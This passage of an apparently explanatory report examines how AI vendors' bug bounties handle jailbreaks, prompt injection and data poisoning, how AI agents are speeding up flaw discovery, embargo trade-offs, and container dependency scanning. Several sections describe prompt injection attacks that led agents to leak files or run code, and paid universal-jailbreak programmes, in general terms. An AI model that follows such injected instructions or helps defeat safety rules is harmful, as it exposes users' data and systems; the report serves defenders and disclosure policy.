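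The study found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address. Its search of security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web may have missed a few contacts, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss them too. Another 40% of the companies paid bounties, 16% had an unpaid disclosure policy, and the rest gave only a contact address. Sellers of data-science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% offering no channel, compared with 8% of model providers.

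Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. The others don't necessarily reject reports about them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention them in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their submission forms, including for vendors that have never mentioned AI. A researcher can send those vendors a report but can't tell beforehand whether they will accept it.

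The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules, and a hallucination is a false answer presented as fact.

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
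| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so the order of neighbouring rows means little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is clear. Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule and are much more reluctant to accept complaints about what the model wrote.

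The policies have changed quickly. Tripadvisor was the first company in the sample to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. Changes remained rare until 2023, when seven companies revised their policies. At least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. More than half of the 205 changes concerned which products or flaws were in scope.

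Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 academic papers and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Vendors mostly lagged behind academics. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample listed such attacks as in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The contrast with the incidents is sharper, since discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of them but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

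That contrast is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the database relies heavily on news reports, and a chatbot's offensive answer is more likely to make the news than an unnoticed theft. Vendors also already know that their chatbots sometimes invent facts, so they have little need for outsiders to report it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track these problems through separate reporting channels and share the data with outside researchers, but do not ask vendors to include the problems in their bounties.

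### Why AI flaws fit the usual process badly

Ordinary disclosure relies on the vendor being able to reproduce a flaw, fix the code and give the fixed version a number. Each of these steps can fail with a language model.

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes how a model's varying answers make it hard for Google's staff to reproduce reports. When an attack doesn't work, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the attack succeeds only about once in a hundred attempts. In the last case, they would have a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Google may also have changed the model since the researcher tested it.

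For attacks that hijack a user's agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The rule saves a lot of staff time, but attackers can make do with a much lower success rate. If 10,000 agents read a malicious web page and the attack works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them.

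Jailbreaks are also harder to fix. A programmer can close an open administrative route with a few lines of code, whereas retraining a model takes longer and may only make a jailbreak less likely to succeed. Brown and Jaycox suspect that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. They also point out that it's hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

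Piao and colleagues found only two vendors that cited the difficulty of a fix as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five cited poor reproducibility and four considered the risk low. The title of their paper comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, and they read such statements as almost admitting that vendors sell products that can't be fixed, at least not directly. But in the next sentence of the rules, Google says it wants to keep the features and add protections against large-scale misuse.

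One flaw can also affect several companies. A jailbreak may work on competing models, and many applications run on someone else's model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation. But the maker of an application may not reveal whose model it uses, so the finder may not know where to send the report. Piao and colleagues suggest that application vendors forward such reports or name their model provider.

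Finally, a hosted service usually has no version number that users can see. OpenAI (2025), which can issue CVE numbers for its own products, generally gives them to flaws in software it distributes and not to flaws on its servers. It also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. Excluding server flaws makes some sense because a CVE number mainly helps operators find out which installations to update, and users of a hosted service have nothing to install. But customers whose data was exposed would still want a public record of the flaw.

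These difficulties don't show that AI needs its own definition of a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues describe an alternative view, in which the method of attack matters less than the security rule it breaks. If an attacker steals customers' data, it matters little whether they used a database command or a sentence in plain English. This view works well for agents that leak files, but it doesn't settle what to do about a jailbreak that affects only the attacker's own conversation.

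### Three flaws and four vendors

Each of the four large vendors has more than one place where a researcher can report findings such as an administrative route that works without a login, a web page whose hidden text makes a user's agent send a private file to a stranger, or a jailbreak that produces harmful instructions.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code, while reports about the model's answers go to a separate email address. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March to complement its security bounty. Google has had a dedicated AI bounty since October 2025 and directs complaints about content to the feedback buttons in its products (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of its assistant and has an option called "AI derived harm" for reports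 about content.

| | Open administrative route | Agent leaks a file | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty | Unclear | Email; separate bounty for some |
| OpenAI | Security bounty | Safety bounty, if reproducible at least half the time | Not in the public bounty; occasional private campaigns |
| Google | Bounty | Bounty of up to $15,000 | Product feedback |
| Microsoft | Bounty of up to $20,000 | Bounty, by severity | "AI derived harm", normally unpaid |

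The administrative route causes no difficulty. It behaves the same way every time, and the vendor can close it.

In the case of the leaked file, Microsoft bases its rating on the harm. The flaw is "Critical" if an attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and "Important" if the user has to click on something. An injection that affects only the attacker normally earns no bounty. The method still affects the bounty somewhat, because Microsoft lists $8,000 for a critical prompt injection and $12,000 for a critical information disclosure. If a report qualifies as both, Microsoft pays the higher amount.

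Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection in its bounty policy. Someone who reports a leak caused by prompt injection could argue that the agent's permissions are part of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic could reply that the model's response caused the leak. The policy is more specific about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to run commands without the user's approval, but warns that it will probably close these reports as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

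When Google's reward programme began, SecurityWeek reported that the maximum of $15,000 was for leaks of sensitive data from Google's flagship and standard products. Google has responded differently to different reports about Antigravity, its coding tool. In November 2025 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that Google had classed one report as intended behaviour. Google also listed data leaks and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as known issues, which made them ineligible for rewards. The following January, the company Pillar Security reported a different prompt injection in Antigravity. Google fixed it by 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. Pillar's attack worked even in Secure Mode, so it broke a boundary that Google had promised to enforce, which may be why Google accepted the report.

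Microsoft likewise normally refuses to pay for patterns of flaws while it looks for a general fix. Not paying repeatedly for the same flaw is reasonable, but users remain exposed until the fix arrives.

These four vendors' public bounties don't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. Google's preference for product feedback is practical because the feedback button records the model version and the user's context, which a finder might leave out of an email. Microsoft sorts content reports by whether it will investigate them, but doesn't assign them a severity.

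Anthropic does pay for some dangerous jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers accepted applicants up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. Participants must get the model to give detailed answers to a fixed set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic then grades the answers for detail and accuracy, which avoids much of the argument about whether a jailbreak matters.

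### Payment, secrecy and legal protection

Vendors generally pay at least as much for AI flaws as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, of which 20 used the same prices as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. AI reports also seem to be about as useful as other reports. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google received roughly 140 in the first year and that about one in six led a product team to act, similar to the rate for its other bounties. By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports.

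The write-up can matter as much as the flaw. Microsoft's awards for Copilot range from $100 to $30,000, and an incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. Microsoft also asks for the conversation's ID, which should help its staff find the exchange. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI.

The secrecy terms differ more. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication, and Brown and Jaycox sum up its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence". In July 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules required finders to wait for permission, which the company aimed to give within 90 days. Anthropic's public bounty forbids finders to tell anyone until they have written confirmation, and its policy sets no deadline for giving it. If Anthropic never replied, the finder would have to stay silent or break the policy that the safe harbour depends on.

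Anthropic's jailbreak programme is stricter still. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because a published jailbreak might help someone get dangerous biological information from another company's model. As written, the terms also prevent participants from warning that other company without Anthropic's consent. But Anthropic promises in its public bounty never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other organisations' services. An exception for other vendors' security teams would remove the contradiction at little risk.

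Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses, which offer legal protection, in 67% of policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it alone decides who has done so. Unlike CISA's sample clause, Anthropic's promise doesn't include an offer to confirm that it gave permission if a third party sues. It is unclear whether the promise covers people testing jailbreaks, since the bounty excludes jailbreaks.

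### Fixes that nobody announces

A vendor can repair a hosted model without telling anyone. Users see no new version, there may be no CVE number, and the finder can no longer demonstrate the flaw. CISA's guide opposes silent fixes, but mainly for software that customers have to update themselves. For a hosted service, the objection is that customers don't learn they were at risk and competitors don't learn to check for the same flaw.

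*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Researchers have long complained that vendors of all kinds reply slowly, argue about severity and give little feedback. Piao and colleagues mention a team that reported an invisible-character attack to several commercial language services but got little response. Most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

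Vendors reasonably worry about publishing a prompt that still works elsewhere. They could instead publish a short notice with the dates, the product and the kind of data at risk, which would give customers most of the information they need without helping an attacker much.

### A common form for AI flaws

Several researchers have proposed a separate disclosure process for AI, covering bias and safety failures as well as security. Organisers tried one at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received a description of what a model was meant to do and submitted statistical evidence that it did something else. An independent panel settled disputes.

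Longpre and co-authors argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable, so a report written for one organisation was of little use to the next. They favoured a broad definition of a flaw that included unwanted effects no attacker had caused. FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, applies that definition.

The survey behind it shows why a finder might give up on reporting a flaw. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the user had accessed it, although developers need both. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. Only Google and CERT/CC asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to.

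FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the appropriate authorities instead of taking the report, because possessing or sending the evidence can be illegal. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and finders can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

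The tool then produces a machine-readable report. The finder can download it or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. If the report names a model, the tool suggests organisations to notify. The tool does not store a copy, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also asked security researchers to try early versions of the tool on real flaws the researchers had found, and changed confusing questions as a result. They haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

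A common form saves the finder from typing the same details five times, but each vendor still applies its own scope, so a jailbreak that Google excludes from its bounty remains excluded however well the finder describes it. Sending one report to several places can also conflict with a vendor's secrecy terms. For example, using FLARE-AI to report an unfixed flaw in Claude Code to Anthropic and a public database on the same day would seem to break Anthropic's rule against telling third parties before it gives written confirmation. Until vendors allow finders to copy in trusted coordinators such as CERT/CC, a careful finder would have to send the report only to the vendor and wait.

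## What happens to disclosure when AI finds the flaws?

Most disclosure practices date from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks, and developers usually received reports at a pace they could handle. AI agents have made the search much easier for researchers who report what they find and for attackers who keep it secret. Developers still have to check each report, write a fix and persuade operators to install it.

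### The rise in discoveries

In August 2026 the security company Mandiant published early results from a system of AI agents that searches source code for flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, the agents build a threat model, look for places where outside data enters the program, and follow that data through the code. They then propose possible flaws and try to disprove each one. Human consultants test the remaining flaws by reproducing the attacks, discard false alarms and duplicates, and prepare the reports. Mandiant found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in two days while helping one client respond to a security incident.

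Over ten months the system produced tens of thousands of findings, but these had led to only 12 CVE numbers, and about a dozen more findings were still in disclosure. This may be partly because much of the code belonged to clients, and flaws in a company's private software don't normally get CVE numbers. The two-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how many reports a public project's developers should expect.

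In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its Claude Mythos model to find flaws in other people's software. According to *Policy Pulse*, the model found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had formally reported 530 of these to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had also passed on 1,129 findings without vetting them. Some of the 530 reports may have been only days old, so the share patched has presumably risen since. But maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

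Researchers have turned the same tools on AI-serving software. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how the security company Wiz had Claude Code search LiteLLM's source for features that pass user input to something that runs code. An attacker could have given an agent much the same instructions. One of the flaws found this way was in LiteLLM's support for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Anyone could open a session with a made-up token, and Wiz confirmed the problem on hundreds of gateways on the open internet. Another flaw let a logged-in user run commands as root.

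The security company Varonis learned of an undocumented feature in Microsoft's Copilot by repeatedly asking Copilot about its own design. The feature ran prompts automatically, and Varonis used it in an attack that could steal data after a single click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers on 18 August, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The public databases are also falling behind. A US government inspector found that the backlog at the National Vulnerability Database had grown from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000, and might reach 60,000 during 2026. AI is probably not the only cause, because the inspector also criticised how NIST runs the database.

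It is unclear whether the flood of reports will last. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who blames decades of careless programming for the number of flaws AI now finds. Clive Robinson, a commenter on the post, concluded from this that if AI agents are mostly finding old mistakes, developers face a very large clean-up and then far fewer reports.

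LiteLLM's record at first fits that prediction. Its developers reported 58 fixed advisories over four weeks in the spring, and LiteLLM's *June Townhall Updates* reports 24 security fixes over a later four weeks. But an outside review that autumn found enough flaws for several more weeks of security releases. Developers also keep adding code, and a better model may find flaws that an earlier one missed, so the clean-up could go on for years.

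### How soon attacks follow

The time between a flaw's publication and the first attack is hard to measure for AI-serving software, because catalogues of exploited flaws record when an entry was added, which may be long after the first attack. In one week of August 2026, for example, CISA added to its catalogue flaws in Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, and MLflow, which developers use to track and store models. The Ray flaw's CVE number dates from 2025. Torres (2026), in *LiteLLM LiteLLM*, notes that the security company VulnCheck listed two LiteLLM flaws as exploited on 26 November, citing public reports of attacks, although CISA had not listed them.

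CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalogue a week after Microsoft described a break-in that may have used it. The agency began accepting nominations from outside researchers in June, which may help.

Some attacks come much sooner. Attackers reportedly began exploiting a login bypass in JFrog's Artifactory, a server where companies store packages and container images, days after the flaw became public (Kovacs, 2026, *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*). At NEAR AI, the attacker apparently used the SGLang flaw before SGLang's developers knew about it, so operators had no patch to install.

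CISA had added GPUStack, a program for running models on a group of GPU machines, to its catalogue by 10 November. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) explains that anyone could become an administrator if the operator ran a reverse proxy on the same machine. The developers of other engines recommend a proxy as protection, so some of the exposed operators were probably trying to be careful. Version 2.2.2 fixes the flaw, but Suriq also tells operators to revoke any API keys an intruder may have created and to replace their cloud credentials.

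These cases are too few and too different to give a useful average. Still, anyone running an exposed gateway or engine should probably plan for attacks within days of publication.

### The work that falls on maintainers

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote to the oss-security mailing list about "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Walton (2026) quotes and replies to his message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

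An agent can write a plausible report in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to discover that the attack works only on the agent's own misconfigured copy. Duplicate reports take time too. People who run similar models on the same code will tend to find the same flaw but may describe different ways of reaching it, so the maintainer has to read each report closely enough to recognise the common cause.

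A security firm, Veria Labs, helps LiteLLM's maintainers with triage, and the project automatically scans every proposed code change. A project that two volunteers run in the evenings probably can't pay for that.

Maintainers can use AI as well. Walton relays Anthropic's suggestions that models could make a first assessment of reports, group duplicates and draft patches. He thinks these are good ideas for projects with thorough tests. After a change to a login check, for instance, the tests should confirm that a valid key still works and that a forged one doesn't. Without both tests, a tired maintainer might approve a model's patch that locks out legitimate users or leaves the hole open.

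### Whether secrecy still buys time

Stanley was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws that researchers find with language models, because he assumed that other people could easily find them too. His argument is easier to assess with some numbers. Suppose that outsiders rediscover a given flaw at a steady rate, on average once every D days. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of T days is

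1 − e^(−T/D)

If D, the average number of days before someone else finds the flaw, is 200, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 36%. If AI cuts D to 20, that chance rises to 99%, and even a three-week embargo has a 65% chance of rediscovery. These values of D are invented, and the second finder may be another honest researcher, as happened with Starlette. But the example shows why a long embargo becomes too risky when searching for flaws takes little effort.

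They don't support abandoning embargoes altogether. Even if D is only 20, a one-week embargo has a 70% chance of ending before anyone else finds the flaw, whereas immediate publication reveals the flaw to every attacker on the first day. But finishing a good fix within a week is hard when there are dozens of other reports to read.

Stanley also worried that maintainers might leak a secret by asking a hosted model to help with the patch, since providers may train later models on the conversation. He did not know how long such a leak would take. The risk depends on the provider's terms, and many providers promise not to train on business customers' data. Theft is a more immediate worry, because attackers copied prompts from three inference providers for months in 2026.

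Even if everyone keeps quiet about a flaw in an open-source project, publishing the fix reveals it. Anyone can compare the new release with the previous one and see which lines changed. If the developers have added a check that rejects a certain kind of request, an attacker knows roughly what to send to servers that haven't updated. The attacker can then refine the request by testing it on a private copy of the old version. People have done this by hand for decades, but a model can read every change in every release and pick out the ones that look like security fixes.

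LiteLLM's developers assume that attacks now follow releases rather than advisories. LiteLLM (2026) gives no measurements to support this, but the assumption is prudent. It also strengthens the argument against silent fixes, because an attacker may use a model to find a fix that operators never hear about.

### What the AI companies do with the flaws they find

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets rules for reporting flaws in other people's software. A security engineer must review every report of a flaw that an automated system found. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. Reports normally include the affected versions and, where possible, steps for reproducing the attack or a container image in which to try it. OpenAI therefore does much of the checking that the software's maintainer would otherwise have to do.

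OpenAI reports flaws to vendors privately and sets no fixed deadline. It may publish if the vendor agrees, if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted with enough diligence. It may also publish to protect its own interests or the public's. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix properly.

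OpenAI's open-ended embargo is considerate towards a volunteer with a hundred reports to answer. But OpenAI alone decides when a vendor has been too slow, so neither the vendor nor its users can tell when the details will be published. A fixed deadline, such as the Zero Day Initiative's 120 days, is at least predictable. If rediscovery is becoming faster, an open-ended embargo also gets riskier each week.

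Under the policy, when OpenAI finds a flaw, its staff check whether the company uses the affected software and alert the relevant teams if it does. Any sensible finder would do the same, but it is awkward when a company's models examine a large amount of software, because the company then learns of many flaws before its competitors and the public do.

Anthropic's figures from Glasswing suggest a mixed approach to checking, with 530 formal reports and more than twice as many unvetted findings. Sending unvetted findings can be reasonable, since a well-staffed project may prefer to have them early and judge them itself. A small project would probably rather wait for a shorter, more reliable list. The finder could ask the maintainers which they want.

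### Paying for repairs

The security firm Trail of Bits runs, with OpenAI, a programme for strengthening open-source software called Patch the Planet. The LiteLLM gateway was one of the projects selected. Trail of Bits looked for flaws in it, sorted through reports that independent researchers had already sent, and proposed patches for both. LiteLLM's developers expected to release the fixes over three to four weeks.

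This seems a better use of AI than sending the developers another hundred reports, because it adds people where the work is piling up. The developers still have to review the patches and support several older versions. LiteLLM also announced the fixes before releasing them, which alerted attackers to unrepaired flaws worth looking for. It has not said how many flaws Trail of Bits found, so outsiders can't yet judge the results.

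Hathaway wants governments and companies to coordinate repairs on a much larger scale and to invest steadily in automated repair. The US government took a step towards this coordination with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directed the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate how flaws are found, findings are checked and the most urgent patches are distributed. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

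A clearinghouse could spare maintainers some duplicate reports, for example when two companies' models find the same flaw. But as *Policy Pulse* points out, the order doesn't specify how flaws found by models should reach the people who can fix them. The newsletter's publisher, disclose.io, works on disclosure policies and so has an interest in that gap, but the criticism is fair. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also attract spies. Some vendors may hesitate to tell the NSA about flaws in their products, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones.

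### LiteLLM's private fixes

LiteLLM's developers tried another way of gaining time. On 6 October 2026 they finished a fix for a critical flaw that affected only installations with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach the gateway could become its administrator and, in some configurations, run commands on the machine. The developers put corrected versions in a private registry, gave enterprise customers credentials to download them, and kept the fix out of the public releases until 27 October.

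The argument for releasing a patch privately to customers first is strong when attackers study every public patch. Customers can test and install the new version before most attackers can compare it with the old one. If the patch is public from the start, attackers can begin at the same moment as operators, and their agents don't have to wait for a maintenance window.

LiteLLM calls the trial successful but doesn't say how many customers upgraded in time. Telling customers about the fix and making sure they had installed it was harder than building the registry, and this extended the embargo by a week. In the announcement that ended the embargo, the company asked enterprise customers who had received no notice to get in touch, so it evidently wasn't sure it had reached everyone.

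The trial also didn't test the hardest case, a flaw in the code that everybody runs. Its flaw affected only enterprise installations, so keeping the fix from users of the free version did them no harm. With a flaw in the shared code, the same procedure would protect paying customers and leave the rest vulnerable for three weeks. Those users couldn't even decide to switch the gateway off for a while, because they wouldn't know that anything was wrong. At the end of October, LiteLLM was still considering how to include them.

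Giving more organisations access to the private registry would be fairer, but it would make the fix harder to keep secret. During the trial, LiteLLM continued to publish new versions both privately and publicly. Anyone with one customer's credentials could have compared the two builds of the same release, and the fix would probably have been most of the difference. A registry open to thousands of organisations would have thousands of sets of credentials, any one of which would be enough for a thief to make that comparison.

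Outside programmers can't review a private patch. LiteLLM's first fix for the Host-header bypass was incomplete, and fewer people could notice a similar gap in a patch that wasn't public.

The registry also took a lot of work to run. LiteLLM's staff had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of the three weeks correcting older versions. The company has since replaced the temporary registry with a permanent one and still promises to publish every fix eventually. A short, fixed embargo would limit the harm to users outside the registry, and LiteLLM could publish the end date in advance so that these users have staff ready to update.

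### LMCache and publication without a fix

The day after LiteLLM began its private trial, JFrog's researchers disclosed a critical, unpatched flaw in the caching add-on LMCache. In one mode, LMCache runs as a separate server shared by several engine workers. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that this server accepted messages without a login and unpickled part of each one before checking its type. An attacker could run commands by sending one message, and on the project's official container images those commands ran as root.

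| October 2026 | LiteLLM's enterprise flaw | LMCache's CVE-2026-105192 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Developers finish the fix and offer it privately | A GitHub user publicly reports six other alleged flaws |
| 7 October | Embargo continues | JFrog publishes the flaw; no fixed version exists |
| 16 October | Embargo continues | An advisory gives 0.5.6 as the fixed version |
| 27 October | Developers publish the fix and the advisory | |

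The flaw had been in LMCache since version 0.3.9, released a year earlier. It followed the same pattern as the ShadowMQ flaws that Oligo Security had publicised in 2025, so an attacker who asked a model to look for pickle and ZeroMQ in AI software could have found it without JFrog's help. That weakens the case for keeping it secret for long.

Publication was useful mainly because operators could protect themselves without a patch. By default the server listens only to programs on its own machine, and an operator who had changed that setting could change it back. Some had probably changed it without thinking about it, because LMCache's own Kubernetes example made the server listen on every network interface. Operators who copied the example were exposed to any machine that could reach the port.

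Operators who shared one cache between several machines had no such easy fix. JFrog advised them to keep the port on a trusted network, but any machine that could connect could still run commands. They had to accept that risk or switch off the shared cache, which would have slowed their service. The advisory also didn't explain how to tell whether someone had already attacked the server.

The developers fixed the flaw quickly. OffSeq lists version 0.5.6 as fixed in an entry dated 16 October, nine days after JFrog published the flaw. The developers replaced pickle with a format that accepts only approved types of data, changed the Kubernetes example to listen locally, and stopped running the containers as root. They were already testing 0.5.6, in which they had tightened another network setting, when JFrog published, though public pressure may have hastened the work.

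Publication probably helped operators who read the advisory and could restrict the port that day, but probably hurt those who missed it, because for nine days anyone could read how the attack worked and no update would stop it. Whether JFrog should have waited depends largely on when it first contacted the maintainers and what they replied. A short delay would have been safer for most users if the maintainers had promised a release within two weeks, but the warning was overdue if they had not answered for months.

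## What does dependency scanning catch, and how fast should updates go in?

An advisory about LMCache helps only the operators who know they are running it. Many may not know, because an inference image can contain hundreds of packages, most of them chosen by other people. A dependency scanner lists those packages and looks up the known flaws in each one.

### From a list of packages to a list of flaws

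Trivy and Grype, two open-source scanners, work through an image in roughly four steps:

1. The scanner opens each layer and lists the packages, mostly by reading the records that package managers leave behind when they install something.
2. It converts names and versions to a standard form. A Python package may appear as `typing_extensions` in one file and `typing-extensions` in another, and a lookup under the wrong spelling can come back empty.
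3. It compares each package with advisory databases, which give the range of versions that each flaw affects. CVE-2026-22778 affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, so version 0.14.0 is a match.
4. It reports the matches, usually with a severity and the version that contains the fix.

The third step goes wrong if the scanner uses the wrong database. Linux distributions often repair an old version of a library instead of moving to a new one, a practice called backporting. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Debian 9. Its OpenSSL package still has the original project's version number, 1.1.0l, but Debian has added fixes for 25 later CVEs. A scanner that looked only at the version number would wrongly report all 25. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response* describes an order of sources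 that avoids this: GitHub's advisories for Python and similar packages, the distribution's own notices for operating-system packages, and the US National Vulnerability Database only for whatever is left.

An operator can save the list of packages as an SBOM and check each new CVE against it without having to list the packages again. When JFrog published the LMCache flaw on 7 October 2026, a company with an SBOM for every image could have searched them all for LMCache within minutes. NVIDIA offers downloadable SBOMs for its enterprise containers. It also keeps scanning containers after publication, because an image with no known serious flaws on the day of its release may have several known ones a month later, even though the image itself hasn't changed.

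An SBOM can also be badly incomplete. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) tried two SBOM tools on Gym, OpenAI's library for reinforcement learning. Gym's requirements file named 15 packages, but both tools listed only the five with an exact version number and skipped those with a range. The researchers then generated a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need. Both tools listed the same 32 packages from that file.

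A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records someone's assessment of one flaw in one product and gives a status, such as "not affected" because the program never runs the vulnerable code. Chainguard's *CGA-c2pv-457c-gfq8*, a record for a package that combines Triton with vLLM, lists one vLLM flaw as "Under investigation". NVIDIA issues VEX documents when it has patched a component that scanners still flag, when something else prevents exploitation, or when the scanner's match was wrong.

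Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format, and the software's producer still has to do the analysis. The producer also has a reason to prefer a short list of flaws. A VEX statement can also be true for one customer and false for another. For example, llama.cpp's main server had a flaw that was dangerous only with its sleep feature on, so "not affected" would have misled any operator who had turned it on.

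### Why scanners disagree

Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran three vulnerability scanners on 52,895 widely used images. They found a known flaw in 96% of the images and a critical one in 93%. But the scanners seldom reported the same flaws. Of all the flaw-and-package pairs reported, 67% came from a single scanner and only 2.7% from all three. Even the best scanner found only two-thirds of the pairs.

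Some of the disagreement came from a technical failure. Trivy stopped with an error on a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies were competing for the same cache. Allowing for that raises the three-way agreement to perhaps 3 or 4%, which is still very low.

*Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) found much the same with seven tools and 48 images. The tools' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 findings. Trivy and Grype overlapped most, with 69% of their combined findings in common. The researchers' best explanation was that the tools consult different databases. Docker Hub listed no known flaws in eight of the images, but all seven tools found some in them.

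Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that Trivy and Grype agreed almost perfectly when both started from accurate SBOMs of source code. The packages in those projects came from language registries such as PyPI, where the two scanners probably rely on much the same advisories. A container image adds a Linux distribution with its own notices and backported fixes, which leaves more room for disagreement.

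A large difference between scanners' totals may also mean very little. In *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020), one scanner reported 4,453 flaws that two others did not, and 4,443 of these were in a single package of header files used to compile software. A container runs on its host's kernel, so a kernel flaw attributed to these headers is not a way into the container.

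Kapelinski and colleagues recommend running at least two scanners that use different databases. That makes sense for an image that strangers can reach, if somebody has time to read the longer report.

### False alarms

Zhou and colleagues also checked by hand the 113 flaws that scanners had reported in 16 small open-source projects. They confirmed nine, so 92% were false alarms. In most cases the scanner had correctly identified a vulnerable version, but the project never used the vulnerable part. One Ruby project, for example, got ten alerts about a large web library, nearly all for attacks over HTTP, but it used only a small, unrelated part of the library.

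The sample was small and included only projects with fewer than 20 findings, so the rate for a large inference image could be quite different. Calling these findings "false" also slightly understates the risk, because a programmer may start using the vulnerable part later.

Reachability analysis automates part of this check by tracing which functions a program can call. It cut the 113 findings to 42 and kept all nine real ones. On 12 projects written in Go, it cut 121 findings to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form, but most databases describe them only in prose, if at all. For Python, the main language of vLLM and LiteLLM, someone usually has to identify the affected functions first.

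Scanners that search images for passwords and keys do worse. One flagged something in 77% of the images that Kapelinski and colleagues examined, but only three of the 1,100 findings they read looked like real credentials.

### Flaws that the scanner cannot see

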